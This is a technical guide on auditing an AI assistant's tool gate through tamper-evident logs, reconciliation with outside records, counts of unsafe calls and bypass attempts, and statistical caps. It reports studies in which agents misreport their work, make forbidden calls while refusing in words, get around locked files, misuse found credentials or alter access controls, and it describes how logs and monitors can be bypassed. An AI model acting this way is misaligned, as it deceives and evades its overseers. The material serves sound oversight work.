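*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) shows how to use such a tree for a log that keeps growing and whose operator nobody trusts. The paper's prototype needed 3 kilobytes of data to prove that a random event was present in a log of 80 million events, where a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. Certificate Transparency uses essentially the same tree for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. Its specification, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), also adds different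 prefixes to entries and pairs of digests before hashing them, which prevents anyone from passing off a pair as an entry.

Crosby and Wallach also store summaries in the tree. If every node includes the largest payment below it, the accountant can ask for all recorded payments over €500 and verify that the firm has left none out. The firm can skip any branch whose largest payment is €500 or less, because the root covers the summaries too.

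Neither kind of proof helps if the firm keeps two versions of the log and shows one to the accountant and the other to the bank, because each version can be consistent with its own earlier roots. Certificate Transparency has this weakness, so Laurie and colleagues treat each log as a trusted third party. Crosby and Wallach propose that auditors compare the roots they have received, or that the log's operator publish each root where everyone can see it. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, no check on a single log revealed a second version, but comparison with the anchored roots revealed it in all ten cases.

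Somebody also has to check the log. Crosby and Wallach point out that an operator that knows nobody will audit a particular root can change the entries under it without risk of being caught. The accountant doesn't have to check everything, though. Regular consistency proofs and checks on a random sample of payments would very likely expose repeated tampering.

### Three agent logs compared

Kodathala's gateway, aiAuthZ, has a log with a different structure from the other two systems, and only one of the three publishes anchors itself.

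| | aiAuthZ | Agent Flight Recorder | PunkGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Hash chain | Hash chain plus a Merkle tree for each batch | One growing Merkle tree |
| Keys | The gateway holds the users' keys and the encryption key; the chain has no key | The operator holds the encryption keys and signs the anchors | The program signs its roots on the user's machine |
| Anchors | None by default; the operator can export the latest fingerprint | A root for each batch, on a public blockchain | None yet; the program can export signed roots |
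| Median or maximum time | At most 0.03 ms per decision | Median of 0.048 ms per event | Median of 0.7 to 1.3 ms per action |

aiAuthZ's separate machine protects the log against the assistant but not against the firm's own administrator. Kodathala acknowledges that somebody with full access could rewrite the whole log undetected unless the operator anchors it. Users and the gateway also share the keys that authenticate users' messages. The gateway could therefore forge a message from the office manager, and an outsider who distrusts the firm has no way to rule that out.

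PunkGo has a similar limit. When Zhang edited a stored entry directly, the inclusion proof failed against the original root, exposing the change. But an attacker with full control of the computer could rebuild the entire tree and produce a new root, a case Zhang explicitly excludes. PunkGo also records, without checking, what the agent reports about commands it ran elsewhere, so an intact entry could contain a false account of a payment.

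Agent Flight Recorder can detect changes to any part of the log before the last anchor, even if the operator made them. With all its layers on, it detected every edit, deletion and reordering in the tests. That result doesn't cover an attacker who takes over the machine and cuts off the end of the log. Detecting that would require a copy of the log stored elsewhere.

The times come from different machines and cover different work, so they don't show which system is fastest. PunkGo's figure includes saving the entry to disk, while Agent Flight Recorder's excludes the time for an anchor to reach the blockchain. Plain logging took 0.020 ms in Bindschaedler and colleagues' test, so the protection added about 0.027 ms. All of these times are tiny next to the model calls in Kodathala's experiments, which took 1.1 to 12.5 seconds.

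The log's growth could be a bigger problem than its speed. PunkGo loads every digest in the tree each time it adds an entry, and Zhang gave up on a test with 100,000 entries because filling the log took too long. The firm's assistant would reach that size in two months. Zhang describes the fix as an engineering change, since the tree doesn't require loading every digest.

### Erasing personal data from a permanent log

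The log may contain personal data, such as the staff list in the email the gate blocked. If a former employee asks the firm to erase her data, deleting the entry would break the chain.

The solution is to keep the content out of the chain from the start. The gate encrypts the email and stores it separately, and the chained entry contains its digest instead, with the time, decision and other fields. To erase the email, the firm deletes the encrypted copy or destroys its key. The entry doesn't change, so every fingerprint and anchor still matches. The auditor can confirm that the gate denied an email at 09:26 but can no longer read it.

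aiAuthZ does this by clearing the encrypted content of old entries and marking them as redacted. It never deletes the entries themselves, and it adds a new one for the redaction, so the erasure leaves a trace too.

Agent Flight Recorder calculates each event's key from a batch key, and the batch key from a single master secret. During an audit, the firm can therefore hand over the keys to three events without exposing the rest. But Bindschaedler and colleagues note that deleting an event's key doesn't erase anything while the batch key exists, since anyone with the batch key can calculate it again. By the same reasoning, anyone with the master secret can recalculate a deleted batch key. A firm that expects erasure requests would do better to create an independent random key for each person, and to make sure that no copy of a destroyed key survives in a backup.

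The remaining digest can also reveal information about the erased content. If the content was a salary, somebody could hash every plausible amount until one matched. Sharif's format has this weakness when it keeps a fingerprint of the original content to prove that the content once existed. The gate can prevent such guessing by adding a long random value to the content before hashing it, then erasing that value along with the content. Zhang proposes hashing the encrypted text, which also works if no copy of the key survives, though PunkGo doesn't yet implement erasure.

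Fields that stay readable need the same attention. An email address in the recipient field is personal data even after the message has gone, so that field should hold a random reference, and the address should be stored in the erasable part of the entry. Whether destroying keys satisfies a legal duty to erase depends on the jurisdiction and on what the remaining fields reveal, as Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge.

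## Checking that nothing is missing from the log

If the assistant pays a thief through a route that avoids the gate, the gate's log still passes every check in the previous section. The firm therefore has to check separately that the log is complete, using records from another source.

### Two histories with the same log

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* gives a short proof of this problem. Suppose an auditor wants to confirm that every payment on Monday followed the firm's rules. In one history, the assistant paid the printer €640 and the landlord €900 through the gate and made no other payments. In another, it made the same two payments but also used a script that left no log entry to send €1,400 to a stranger. The gate's log is identical in both histories, including its fingerprints, signatures and anchors.

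An auditor who has only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases. The assistant complied in the first history and broke the rules in the second, so either verdict would be wrong in one of them. The auditor can safely conclude only that the log is not enough to determine whether the assistant complied.

The proof assumes that the party under audit may leave out actions but never invents them, and that independent parties accurately record whatever passes through their systems. It shows that if a violation could have happened without changing any independent record, protecting the audited party's own entries cannot establish compliance. It doesn't show how likely such a violation is.

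Disproving a claim of compliance can take much less evidence than proving it. One authentic log entry for a completed €1,400 transfer shows that the assistant broke the €1,000 ceiling, even if other entries are missing. Auditors need to be more careful when the violation is the lack of something, such as an approval. In an example from the paper, a storage migration had destroyed an hour of approval records. The auditor could not call an email from that hour a violation, because its approval might have been among the lost records.

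To make a claim checkable, the firm should specify the following before anyone examines the evidence: the policy version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that will be used to check it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether it is true. Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to support automatic event logs, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others, but it does not specify which records are needed to check a particular claim.

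### An experiment with 28 false records

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* cites an experiment that tested whether a hash chain protects a log from the program that writes it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log kept by aider, a coding harness, and then made aider falsify the log. It left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in 14 others. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs because aider had computed the hashes from the false records. Comparing the log with a ledger kept outside the harness exposed the falsification in every run.

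The ledger came from two sources that the harness could not bypass. A proxy recorded all traffic between the harness and the model, and the sandbox recorded every process that started and every file that changed.

The ledger's perfect score came from the easiest of several tests. In a harder one, the researchers finalized their comparison rules before 84 new runs, then altered copies of 66 of the records. The comparison found 64 of the alterations, and the check for invented or changed content flagged none of the 84 originals. In an earlier test, with the exemptions named in advance, that check flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, mostly because of one harmless condition. A firm that connects two records for the first time should expect similar false alarms.

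The ledger also exposed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, another coding harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This fault and a similar one left gaps in the records of 19 of 28 runs with one model, though each record looked complete.

Even careful readers miss many altered records. The best-performing model recognized 49% of subtly altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Panels of three people recognized 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. When asked directly about records with a missing reply, two models could not distinguish them from unaltered ones.

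The agent's own summary is an even worse substitute for a log, and false denials like the one OpenAI disclosed are not the only problem. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that agents' reports left out about 91% of the actions they had taken. Some reports also described actions that weren't in the logs. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched the test files, not run them.

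### Reconciling the gate's log with outside records

Reconciliation means matching two records of the same activity, in both directions. Going from the gate's log to the bank's statement tests whether the recorded payments happened. Going from the statement to the log tests whether the log includes every payment. For one morning, the result might look like this:

| Gate's log | Outside record | Possible explanation |
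|---|---|---|
| €640 to the printer, allowed | Bank: €640 to the printer | The records agree |
| Staff list to an unknown address, denied | Mail server: no such email | The email did not leave by this route |
| €900 to the landlord, allowed | Bank: no payment | The payment is pending or failed, or the entry is false |
| €180 to the stationer, allowed | Bank: €810 to the stationer | A tool changed the amount after the check, or the entry is wrong |
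| €500 to a new payee, denied | Bank: €500 to that payee | The agent found another route, or a person made the payment |
| No entry | Bank: €250 to an unknown account | The payment bypassed the gate, the log lost its entry, or a person made the payment |

A mismatch is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a bypass. For the €250 payment, the firm should first ask the bank which credential authorized it. If the gateway's key was used, either the gateway failed to log an order or somebody else has the key. If the office manager's login was used, the manager may have paid from home, or the agent may have found a saved password. In the example from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a mail gateway showed four emails from an agent's account, while the agent's log had three. People could use that account too, so the auditor couldn't tell who had sent the fourth. Giving the assistant its own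 bank credential and mail account would remove much of this doubt.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines an action coverage rate, the fraction of relevant actions that appear in the record. The bank made four payments that morning. The log has entries allowing two of them, so its coverage of payments is 50%. The firm can't calculate this from the gate's log alone, because the total number of payments has to come from the bank. The paper separately measures whether each entry has the fields an auditor needs to reconstruct the action.

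Matching works best when both records contain the same identifier. For example, the gate could put its entry number in the payment reference, and the firm could then compare the amount, recipient and date. Comparing only tool names can miss discrepancies in the details of a call. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) describes an agent that reported a search in the Montreal region when its request had specified Ashburn.

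Each outside entry should also match only one entry in the log. Dai and colleagues gave a model their comparison rules and asked it to add false content to records without being detected. The original check accepted all 35 attempts that repeated a genuine sentence, because that sentence appeared in the ledger. After the researchers limited each ledger entry to one match, the check caught all 50 attempts in the next round. The stricter rule also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness. At the firm, this rule would prevent one €640 bank payment from confirming two €640 entries in the log.

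A denied call has no outside effect, so the firm can't use bank statements or mail records to find one that is missing from the gate's log. To check its count of bypass attempts, the firm needs a record of what the model proposed. Dai and colleagues retrieved one model provider's stored copies of 708 calls, and all matched the outside ledger exactly. Where a provider offers such copies, they are useful evidence because the agent's operator can't change them.

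### How independent the second record is

Comparing a log with a second record can reveal missing tool calls that other checks overlook. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) deleted tool calls from the records of 48 agent runs. A format check accepted every damaged record, because a list with missing calls is still a valid list. A check for required tools caught only half of them, because the deleted tools were optional in the other runs. Comparison with a second record, made as each tool finished, caught every deletion and raised no false alarms. But the same process produced both records, so an action it failed to observe could be missing from both, and the comparison would not reveal it.

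The bank's records are a better second source for payments than another log inside the harness. No outside company records local actions such as deleting a file, so the firm has to record them itself. Vispute and Kadam intercept tool requests, shell commands and file changes separately and store the results where the agent can't edit them. *AgentSight* (2025) observes network traffic and operating-system calls from the kernel.

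The source of a record also determines which false results it can expose. In another of Dai and colleagues' experiments, the harness changed a failed software test to a pass before either the model or the log received the result, so the record of model traffic contained the same false result as the log. The operating system's record showed that the test process had ended with a failure code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. If a faulty payment tool gave both the assistant and the log the wrong amount, the firm would need the bank's record to detect the error.

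Some actions may leave no trace in either record. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose chained records for many of a harness's internal operations, but acknowledge that an attacker could still steer the agent to a channel that nobody logs. Reconciliation therefore requires the inventory of routes compiled before deployment and an outside record for each route that remains open.

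### Why the gate cannot certify itself

Suppose the gate's monthly report lists 50,000 calls and no violations. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, argues that such a result is circular because the software being evaluated is also the measuring instrument. The report covers only calls that reached the gate. If a script bypassed the gate to make a payment, the report would not count it as a call or a violation, and the reported violation rate would still be zero. Running the same rules over the same log again wouldn't reveal the payment.

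Goujon proposes counting bypasses from the records of the systems that carry out the actions. The firm could then claim, for example, "From 1 to 30 November, we compared every payment from this account with the gate's log and detected no bypasses." A single payment that the assistant made without going through the gate would refute this claim. The payment would count as a bypass even if an approval was on file, because an agent can have permission for an action and still carry it out by another route.

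The claim also has to specify what the comparison covered. A count of zero means little if the comparison left out one of the firm's accounts or the bank's data stopped arriving on the tenth. Goujon would also publish the number of actions compared and treat any action of unknown origin as the agent's. The method still misses actions that an agent gets a person or a script to perform under their own identity, such as a payment the accountant makes after a misleading email from the agent.

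The firm should also test whether its comparison can detect a bypass. Dai and colleagues compared 199 clean records with ledgers from the wrong runs, and their check flagged every one. The firm could make a one-cent payment outside the gate and see whether the next reconciliation detects it.

### What complete records cost

In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) consider a bank whose agents sign up new clients. They argue that storing and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool call would cost too much to be practical, and recommend logging more where the risk is higher. They cite network monitoring, where operators may record only one packet in a thousand. Reconciliation would not work with that kind of sampling, because a payment missing from the log might have bypassed the gate or might just not have been sampled. The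 bank should therefore log every payment and outgoing email, and save money by logging fewer reasoning steps and low-risk reads.

The second record takes up space too. In one of Dai and colleagues' tests, the ledger needed at least 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checked. It actually took 2.78 times as much, because two harnesses rewrote their whole record at every step and the researchers kept each version. A bank statement is far smaller, but the firm must keep it and the matching log entries long enough to compare them and settle disputes. If the mail provider deletes its delivery records after 30 days, investigators who start on day 60 have nothing to compare the log with. Shah and Kathrotia add that when an agent has long-term memory, the history behind a stored memory must last as long as the memory does.

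More records also mean more copies of personal data. A full record of model traffic would include every email the assistant had read. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends that the second record keep only the fields needed for a verdict. Any full text the firm needs can go in a separate encrypted store, like the content behind the gate's own log. But Nian and colleagues prove that a single missing field can make a rule impossible to check, so the firm should work out which fields each rule needs before deciding what to leave out.

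The bank, the mail provider and the model provider each hold part of the evidence, but Srikumar and Nguyen observe that such parties don't share their data. *Notarized Agents* proposes that every service sign a receipt for each call it receives, encrypt it for the agent's owner and publish it in a shared log. Neither the agent nor its operator could forge a receipt without the service's key. Each receipt takes 467 bytes and needs about 0.45 milliseconds of processing. The contents stay private, but anyone can see which service signed a receipt and which receipts belong to the same access token.

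Receipts can also be missing without the owner knowing. If the shared log holds twenty receipts and its operator returns only ten, all ten pass their checks, and the owner can't tell that the others exist. According to the paper, no services had adopted the scheme in 2026, so for now the firm depends on whatever its providers already offer. Before it signs a contract with a bank or mail provider, it should ask how long that company keeps its records and whether exports include an identifier that the gate can also log.

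## Defining and counting unsafe calls and bypass attempts

Once the firm trusts its log, it can count what the assistant did wrong. A report of 60 unsafe calls in a month could mean that the assistant requested 60 forbidden transfers and the gate stopped them all, or that all 60 went through. The count is also hard to judge without knowing the total number of calls or tasks.

### Four counts

Suppose the manager asks for a summary of March's invoices, and one invoice contains an injected instruction to pay a stranger. The assistant has the transfer tool, although it doesn't need it for a summary. The model calls the tool with the stranger's account number. The gate accepts the call as a draft for the manager to approve, the manager approves it without looking closely, and the transfer goes through. The firm can count events at each stage.

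Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, give formulas for three of the four counts. Their system derives a short-lived permission from each user request and checks the agent's calls against it. They count a call as unsafe if the current request doesn't justify it, even if the agent's general permissions would allow it. They give no formula for attempts but report the share of attack tasks in which the model proposed an unsafe call.

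| Count | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Risky tools exposed | Unjustified high-risk tools that the model can see | All unjustified high-risk tools |
| Unsafe calls attempted | Attack tasks in which the model proposes an unsafe call | Attack tasks |
| Unsafe calls accepted | Unjustified calls accepted as a draft, for a preliminary check, for confirmation or for execution | Attack or mismatch tasks |
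| Unsafe effects completed | Unsafe calls that succeed | Attack or mismatch tasks |

An accepted unsafe draft counts even if it has had no effect yet, because a busy reviewer might still approve it. In 198 trials with attacks or ambiguous requests, Zhu and Wang's system accepted 40 unsafe drafts (20.2%) and completed no unsafe effects. Reporting only completed effects would leave out those 40 drafts. The zero is also weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because the system finished none of the 108 legitimate trials without a review step.

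The counts can change independently. In another of their tests, three models each received 54 attack tasks and proposed unsafe calls in 50% to 93% of them when every tool was visible. Hiding the tools that a request didn't need lowered this to between 44% and 70%, and a check on the arguments then rejected all the remaining unsafe calls. Combining the counts hides such differences. On an older combined indicator, a gateway without the new system scored 100% unsafe in a test where it completed no unsafe effects, because the indicator counted a visible risky tool as a failure.

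### One set of runs, several rates

Suppose the assistant carries out 1,000 tasks and makes 20,000 tool calls. In 100 of the tasks, it has an opportunity to break a rule, such as an injected instruction or an invoice that would exceed the daily ceiling. It makes at least one unsafe call in 20 of those tasks, for a total of 60 unsafe calls. The gate blocks 57 of them, and the other three, each from a different task, take effect.

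| Denominator | Attempted | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 tool calls | 60 calls, 0.3% | 3 calls, 0.015% |
| 1,000 tasks | 20 tasks, 2% | 3 tasks, 0.3% |
| 100 tasks with an opportunity | 20 tasks, 20% | 3 tasks, 3% |
| 60 unsafe calls | – | 3 calls, 5% |

The bottom row is the gate's miss rate. The attempt rates measure the assistant's behavior, and the other completion rates depend on both the assistant and the gate.

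The rate per call is the easiest to improve without making anything safer. If the assistant made another 20,000 harmless mailbox searches, its attempt rate would fall from 0.3% to 0.15%. The manager can use the rate per task to see what share of jobs involve a violation. The rate per opportunity is the best for predicting what would happen in a month with more attacks, but somebody has to identify the opportunities, which is much harder in a real mailbox than in a test where the tester planted them.

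Retries can make up most of a count of calls. In *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of coding agents under a strict security policy, 675 of 2,051 trials had at least one blocked action. Trials that hit the network block averaged 10.5 such denials, compared with 1.4 for blocks on privileged operations. Network denials made up 90.5% of the total, so the total mostly measures how often agents retried a connection. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), agents tried to cross a gate in only 5 of 90 steps, but one run included seven denied requests. The firm should report both the number of tasks with an attempt and the number of attempts.

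The rule for scoring a call can matter more than the denominator. Leong scored the same 14,294 trials in three ways. In each trial, a forged record encouraged the model to delete files while another record protected one directory. The average violation rate across 29 model endpoints was 1.21% counting only deletion calls that named the protected directory, 12.9% also counting deletions of a folder that contained it, and 20.2% counting any deletion call. The middle rule seems closest to the harm, because deleting a folder normally deletes everything inside it. But Leong chose that rule after seeing the data and had fixed only the strictest one in advance. The firm should define violations by their effects before testing, and keep each call's arguments so that others can rescore the calls.

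### Refusals in words

Refusals are easy to recognize in an agent's replies, which makes them a convenient measure of safety. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether models that refuse in words also refrain from making the forbidden call. They gave six models simulated tools in six fields, including finance and employment, and tried seven attack scenarios in each field. They also varied the system prompt, the wording of the request and the enforcement of the rules. The tests, which included legitimate requests as controls, produced 17,420 usable results in February 2026.

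An interaction had a gap if the model's final reply refused the request and revealed no planted personal data, but the model had attempted a forbidden call. Even with a system prompt that stressed safety, there were 219 such cases, and every model had some. The more useful figure is the share of refusals that came with a forbidden call:

P(forbidden call attempted | refusal in text)

The gap rate, the share of refusals in which the model also attempted a forbidden call, ranged from 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 under the safety prompt to 79.3% for GPT-5.2 under a prompt that encouraged tool use. GPT-5.2 refused in 266 interactions under that prompt and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them. Because the scoring used only the final reply, some models may have looked up the data and then withheld it. The lookup would still be a violation if the firm's rule forbids it. A gap rate of zero doesn't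 prove that a model is safe, because a model that never refuses can't have a gap.

The study also shows that differences in tool use can distort comparisons between models. Under a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted no forbidden call in 80% of attack interactions, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. But it used no tools in 74% of its interactions, and these automatically counted as safe. Among interactions with at least one tool call, the safe share was between 11% and 24% for all six models. The firm should therefore measure completed work as well as attempted forbidden calls.

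Blocking forbidden calls and removing personal data from tool results reduced leaks of that data by 6 to 31 percentage points under the neutral prompt. These measures had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls, although the test could have missed a change smaller than about 10 points. If Cartagena and Teixeira had counted only leaks, they might have concluded that enforcement improved the models' behavior.

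Keyword searches can badly misclassify replies. The first version of Leong's paper reported that GPT-4.1-mini detected forged authority in nearly every trial and deleted the files anyway. In a repeat of the experiment, the keyword search again reported detections, this time in all 150 replies, but two other models acting as judges confirmed none of them. Most of the replies contained the keywords because they said there was no sign of forgery. Leong now warns readers not to cite the first version for its headline results.

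### Attempts against executions

Leong also measured how often models attempted an unauthorized deletion when their input contained a forged record. The rates were 99.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, 100% for GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1, and 0% for Claude Haiku 4.5. An external check rejected every unauthorized call, so the execution rate was zero for all four models. Execution rates alone would make the models look equally safe, although three of them would have deleted the files if the check had failed.

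Leong cautions that these were not end-to-end enforcement tests. The zero execution rate follows from the design of the check, which refuses any call without a valid token. Claude Haiku 4.5's result provides no evidence about the check, because the model made no calls for it to reject.

The sandbox trials mentioned earlier came closer to an end-to-end test because allowed calls deleted real files. Leong compared the files before and after each trial instead of relying on the gate's messages. In one scenario, models made 123 unauthorized attempts across 105 of 150 trials, and none of the attempts deleted anything.

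### What counts as a bypass attempt

The definition of a bypass attempt depends on what the agent seeks, which nobody can observe. In practice, an action should count as an attempt if its success would have produced a denied effect by another route or weakened the gate or the log. Honest mistakes also count under this rule, and an investigator can record the likely cause separately.

Suppose the gate has blocked an email containing the staff list to an unknown address. It has also blocked a €400 transfer to the printer, who has already received €640 that day.

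| The assistant's next action | Unsafe call? | Bypass attempt? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a mailbox search that timed out | No | No |
| Requests the same €400 transfer again | Yes | No, it uses the same route |
| Asks the manager what to do | No | No |
| Emails the number of staff, with no personal data | No | No, it has a different and permitted effect |
| Pays the printer €360, which is within the ceiling | No | No |
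| Puts the staff list in a transfer's reference line | Yes | Yes |
| Sends the €400 to the printer's second bank account | Yes, even if the gate counts by account | Yes |
| Adds the unknown address to the approved list | Yes, if the rules reserve that change for people | Yes, even if it never sends the email |
| Looks for a saved bank key | Depends on the rules | Record it as a warning sign |

An action can be a bypass attempt even if the gate hasn't refused anything. For example, the assistant might write a script to contact the bank directly, which, if it succeeded, would make a payment without the gate's decision.

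The rate depends heavily on which behaviors are counted. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) simulated ordinary errors, such as missing files and unavailable web pages, with no attacker. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs (64.85%), agents responded with at least one behavior that the researchers rated as medium or high severity. These behaviors included false reports and unrequested contact with outsiders as well as attempts to get around access restrictions. Changes to access controls, which are closest to the approved-list example, appeared only 13 times in 912 runs with GPT-5. The 65% rate is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent would tamper with a gate.

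Jha and colleagues also label each behavior as planned, attempted, executed or reported to the user. The last label would be useful to add to the firm's log, because the agent did not report the behavior in half of the runs where it occurred.

### Explicit rules and persistence

Whether an agent knows about a rule affects both its behavior and how the firm should interpret a bypass attempt. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut off 100 real coding sessions partway through. A second model then played the user and supplied the tool results, while a judge scored what the tested agent did next. In one scenario, the agent needed to change a file that turned out to be locked. Each of the three agents tried to get around the lock in 87 to 94 of its 100 runs.

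Without an explicit rule, an agent might reasonably treat a locked file as a fault to fix. Lim and Neo therefore repeated the test with a project instruction against editing locked files or changing their permissions. The count fell to zero for GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro and to 13 runs for Kimi K3. Those 13 runs are much clearer bypass attempts than the earlier ones. The firm should state the rules in the assistant's prompt as well as enforce them at the gate, partly because later attempts are then harder to explain as misunderstandings.

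Another scenario placed a colleague's login details where the agent could find them, and agents misused them in 1 to 6 of 100 runs. In some runs, the agent never did anything that would have revealed the details, so the rate per opportunity must be higher than the reported rate. Lim and Neo don't give the number of opportunities, so that rate can't be calculated.

Agents also tend to keep working after they have enough evidence that they can't finish. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, placed obstacles in software repair tasks and recorded 19,371 runs with eight models. They specified what evidence would be enough to recognize each obstacle, then marked the step at which the agent had it. When only outside help could remove the obstacle, agents had enough evidence after 7.5 steps on average. They then made an average of 38.9 more calls, and 34.0% continued to the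 80-step limit.

Most of this persistence was wasteful but not unsafe by the study's criteria. Chen and colleagues found unsafe requests, such as attempts to read protected credentials or disable tests, in 3.89% of these runs, including requests that the system refused. All of these requests came after the agent had enough evidence to stop. Counting every call after a denial as a bypass attempt would greatly overstate the problem. The firm should still track persistence separately, because unsafe requests are most likely to appear during a long run of failed calls.

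Giving agents a tool to ask a person for help reduced the share of runs with unsafe requests to 0.68%. But in ten runs with a temporary fault, agents used it to give up on a problem that would have cleared after two failed calls. A definition that penalized the first retry would encourage agents to give up early more often.

### Severity and disagreement

A count gives an attempted €5 overpayment the same weight as an attempt to disable the log. Lim and Neo's judges rate severity on two scales: how flagrant an action was and how serious its consequences were. The two ratings can differ widely. A €5 payment made after the firm has revoked access is flagrant but has minor consequences. Sending a staff list to a mistyped address could be an innocent mistake with serious consequences.

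Combining severity and frequency into one score can mislead. Suppose a blocked attempt scores 1 point and a completed disclosure scores 100. In March the assistant makes 300 blocked attempts, for 300 points. In April it makes 150 blocked attempts and discloses the staff list once, for 250 points. April scores better, although most managers would much prefer March. Separate caps for each level of severity avoid this problem.

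Even with a written definition, people and software will label some cases differently. Lim and Neo had a person check 30 of the judges' verdicts, ten for each scenario. The person agreed with the judge on every locked-file and credential case that they could decide. In the third scenario, the user only asked questions, and the judge had to determine whether the agent had changed any files. The person and the judge agreed on 7 of these 10 cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). In all three disputed cases, the agent had edited only comments or documents. The written rule counted such edits but the person did not, so a clearer example in the instructions would probably have prevented the disagreements.

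False alarms matter more when real violations are rare. Cartagena and Teixeira's automatic checks flagged 3.8% of legitimate interactions as forbidden. Of the firm's 1,000 tasks, 20 had an unsafe call. At the same error rate, the other 980 would produce about 37 false alarms. Ordinary office work might produce fewer, because the study deliberately used legitimate requests that were close to forbidden ones. The firm should still have a person review a sample of flagged and unflagged calls before it compares the count with a cap.

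### The incentive to count fewer attempts

A cap on attempts gives the people responsible for meeting it a reason to record fewer attempts. They could merge ten retries into one attempt, label denied calls as technical errors, or stop logging denials altogether, as PunkGo does by default. None of this would change what the assistant tried to do. The cap also discourages improvements to the gate, because a new rule that catches more unsafe calls raises the reported number.

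To limit this, the firm can set its definitions before the measurement period and have somebody other than the gate's operator do the counting. That person should use the model provider's stored copies of the calls, if available, as well as the gate's log. If the definitions change, the firm can score an old month under both versions so that the change doesn't look like an improvement.

The firm should examine a sudden fall in attempts as carefully as a rise. The assistant may be behaving better, but it may also be making fewer calls overall or using a route that nobody records. The firm can test the count by sending ten forbidden transfer requests to the gate from a test account, without telling the person who prepares the monthly report. If the report doesn't include all ten, the firm should fix the counting before it relies on the cap.

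## Setting a cap and showing that it is met

Even a reliable count of unsafe calls doesn't tell the firm how many are too many, or whether a good month was luck.

The €1,000 daily ceiling is a runtime limit that a working gate guarantees, so it raises neither problem. The gate cannot guarantee a cap on unsafe executions, because the calls that count against the cap are the ones the gate failed to stop. The firm can only estimate the rate of those calls, always with some uncertainty.

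### From tolerable harm to a cap

Suppose the firm has grown and its assistant now makes 20,000 tool calls a day. The expected daily loss is

calls per day × attempt rate × miss rate × loss per event

If one call in 1,000 is unsafe, the assistant attempts 20 unsafe calls a day. Suppose the gate misses 17% of them, which is the miss rate of a real classifier discussed in the section on uncertain calls. Then 3.4 unsafe calls take effect each day. If each costs €20, mostly in staff time to reverse it, the firm loses €68 a day.

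The firm can derive a cap from the loss it will accept. If that is €40 a day, it can allow two such events a day, or one in 10,000 calls. It could meet this cap by lowering the miss rate to 10% or the attempt rate to about one in 1,700. The loss per event should be the average over unsafe calls that get through the gate, because the gate may miss the expensive ones most often.

More serious events need their own cap. If a leaked staff list would cost €50,000 and the firm accepts another €40 a day for that risk, it can accept an average of one leak every 1,250 days, or one in 25 million calls. Requirements this strict can be reasonable when there are many chances to fail. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the aviation requirement of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. For a fleet of 1,000 aircraft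 over 30 years, that still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from a single system.

A low failure rate per call can also make at least one failure likely over a day. If each of *n* steps has a probability ε of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000, that chance is 86% over a day of 20,000 calls. Wu and colleagues point out that a constant ε is a modelling assumption, and that it is wrong for a deterministic gate, which blocks the same payload on every retry.

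### How many clean calls are enough

Suppose the firm wants to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one call in 10,000 is an unsafe execution. If the true rate is *p* and calls are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* calls is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The firm needs *n* large enough that a system exactly at the cap would pass by luck at most 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

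Kaur (2026) gives the same figure in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The rule of three approximates the upper bound after *n* clean trials as 3/*n*. Small tests provide very little evidence about rare failures. By Kaur's calculation, a system that fails once in 10,000 trials would pass a 520-prompt test without a failure 95% of the time.

After one failure, the firm can still show that it meets the cap, but it needs a longer test. The test must be long enough that an agent failing at the capped rate would have at most a 5% chance of zero or one failure. With two failures, the 5% limit applies to the chance of two or fewer, and so on.

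| Unsafe executions in the test | Independent calls needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 |
| 1 | About 47,400 |
| 2 | About 63,000 |
| 3 | About 77,500 |

The same reasoning gives an upper bound for any result. The bound is the highest true rate that would produce a count equal to or below the one observed at least 5% of the time. It is one side of the exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) includes a short proof that a bound of this type falls below the true rate at most 5% of the time.

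In the earlier example, the assistant made 20,000 calls and three unsafe ones took effect, a rate of 0.015%. The upper bound on the true rate is 0.039%, or about one in 2,600. These data would therefore not show that the assistant met a cap of one in 5,000 (0.02%), even though the observed rate is below it.

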